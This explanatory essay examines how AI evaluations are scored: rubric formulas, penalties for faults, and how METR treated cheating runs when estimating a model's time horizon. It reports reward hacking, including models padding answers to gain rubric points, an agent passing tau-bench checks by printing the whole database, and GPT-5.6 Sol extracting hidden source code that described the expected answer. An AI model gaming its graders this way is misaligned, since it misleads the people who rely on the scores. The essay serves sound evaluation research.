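Essays and letters to customers are harder for software to grade than a spacecraft's energy use, so evaluators often use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. They use another language model to determine which items apply. Developers use rubrics to compare models and to train them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. The formula adds up the weights of all the items that apply, including negative weights for faults, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 therefore means that an answer meets every positive item and has none of the listed faults.

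Suppose the shop's owner grades replies to complaints. A reply gets 5 points for the correct refund, 3 for a delivery date, 2 for an apology and -4 for promising something the shop doesn't offer. The positive weights add up to 10.

| Reply | Clipped score | Unclipped score | Score if a fault cancels all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three good items | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, plus a false promise | 60% | 60% | 0% |
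| Delivery date and apology only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Blank | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only a false promise | 0% | -40% | 0% |

The third reply leaves out the refund, which is what the customer cares about, and still gets half marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this a central objection to the formula, because a model in training can make up for a missing critical item by satisfying easier ones. One remedy is to group items and award a group's points only if the reply satisfies every item in it.

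When scores are clipped at zero, a false promise doesn't lower the score of a reply that would otherwise get zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, uses the same denominator but doesn't clip, so an answer can score below zero. Its designers want this because a wrong answer with invented details is worse than an unhelpful one.

Even without clipping, adding more to an answer often raises its expected score. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of earning a 2-point item and a 10% chance of triggering the 4-point penalty. On average it gains 0.6 points and loses 0.4, so a model trying to maximize its score should add it. A mistake in the sentence doesn't lower the score unless an item covers it.

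A rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way to get something wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and items that reward it for avoiding something had 8.6%. Models trained on such rubrics wrote longer answers with more incorrect claims. This is consistent with the weighting, but the paper describes its analysis as correlational.

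τ-bench has a crude version of the same problem. Zhu and colleagues found that the grading for 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks only checks whether the reply contains certain text from the database. An agent can pass all of these tasks by printing the whole database.

Researchers have proposed heavier penalties. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a language model set the penalty for each fault to at least the points the answer could still gain from good items. In the shop example, a reply that has only the refund could gain another 5 points, so a false promise should lose at least 5 instead of 4. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels all positive credit after a confirmed fault, as in the last column of the table. This stops a model from making up for a serious fault with easy points. But a reply with one fault then scores the same as a reply with ten, and a single error by the grading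 model can remove all credit from a good answer. Cancelling all credit seems best for a few grave faults that the grader can recognise reliably.

### How many points for a cheating run?

Evaluators must also decide what to do with a run in which the agent reached the target by breaking the rules. METR (2026) faced this decision with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

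| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators drop those runs and 70% if they count them as successes. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, shifts of this size on the longest tasks can change it greatly. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data on several of those tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

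Counting runs with cheating as failures measures how often the model succeeds within the rules, but probably underestimates what it could do without cheating, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures the model's ability to reach the target by any means, including those that work only because of a flaw in the test. Excluding those runs would be fair if the model cheated at random, but would overestimate its ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve.

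METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The standard rule would be too lenient as a training signal. An honest failure and a detected cheat both score 0, so a model that expects to fail loses nothing by cheating. Suppose evaluators catch 80% of cheats, an honest success or an undetected cheat scores 1, and a detected cheat loses c points. Cheating then averages 0.2 - 0.8c, so for a model with no chance of succeeding honestly, honest failure is better only if c is above 0.25. A smaller penalty is enough to deter a model with some chance of honest success, because it gives up that chance when it cheats.

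### Wrong points or a wrong check?

Changing point values can't fix every misleading score. A larger penalty would make the hazardous shortcut in the transport task unattractive, but in KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, the check itself is faulty. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench's tests vary the numbers fed into a program but not their arrangement, so incorrect programs pass, and the benchmark overstates the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Faulty checks can also lower scores. In the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks and lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points.

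Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, similarly distinguish scoring, which assigns credit, from verification, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. They point out that a faulty scoring path can produce a misleading result even if the agent has no strategy, as the idle agent on τ-bench demonstrates. Tampering with the tests is a separate problem that calls for better isolation.

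How much the scores in these benchmarks shape what agents do is harder to measure, because few researchers vary the score itself. METR's three treatments change how evaluators count finished runs, so they can't show whether a model would cheat less under another rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a controlled test because it keeps the rubric items and the training method fixed and changes only how the verdicts are combined.

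Vending-Bench would suit an experiment of this kind. Researchers could run the same models with the current score and with a score that deducts a penalty for each ignored complaint, then compare how many complaints go unanswered. They would need to tell the models about the penalty in one condition and train them with it in another, because models often respond poorly to penalties they have only read about.
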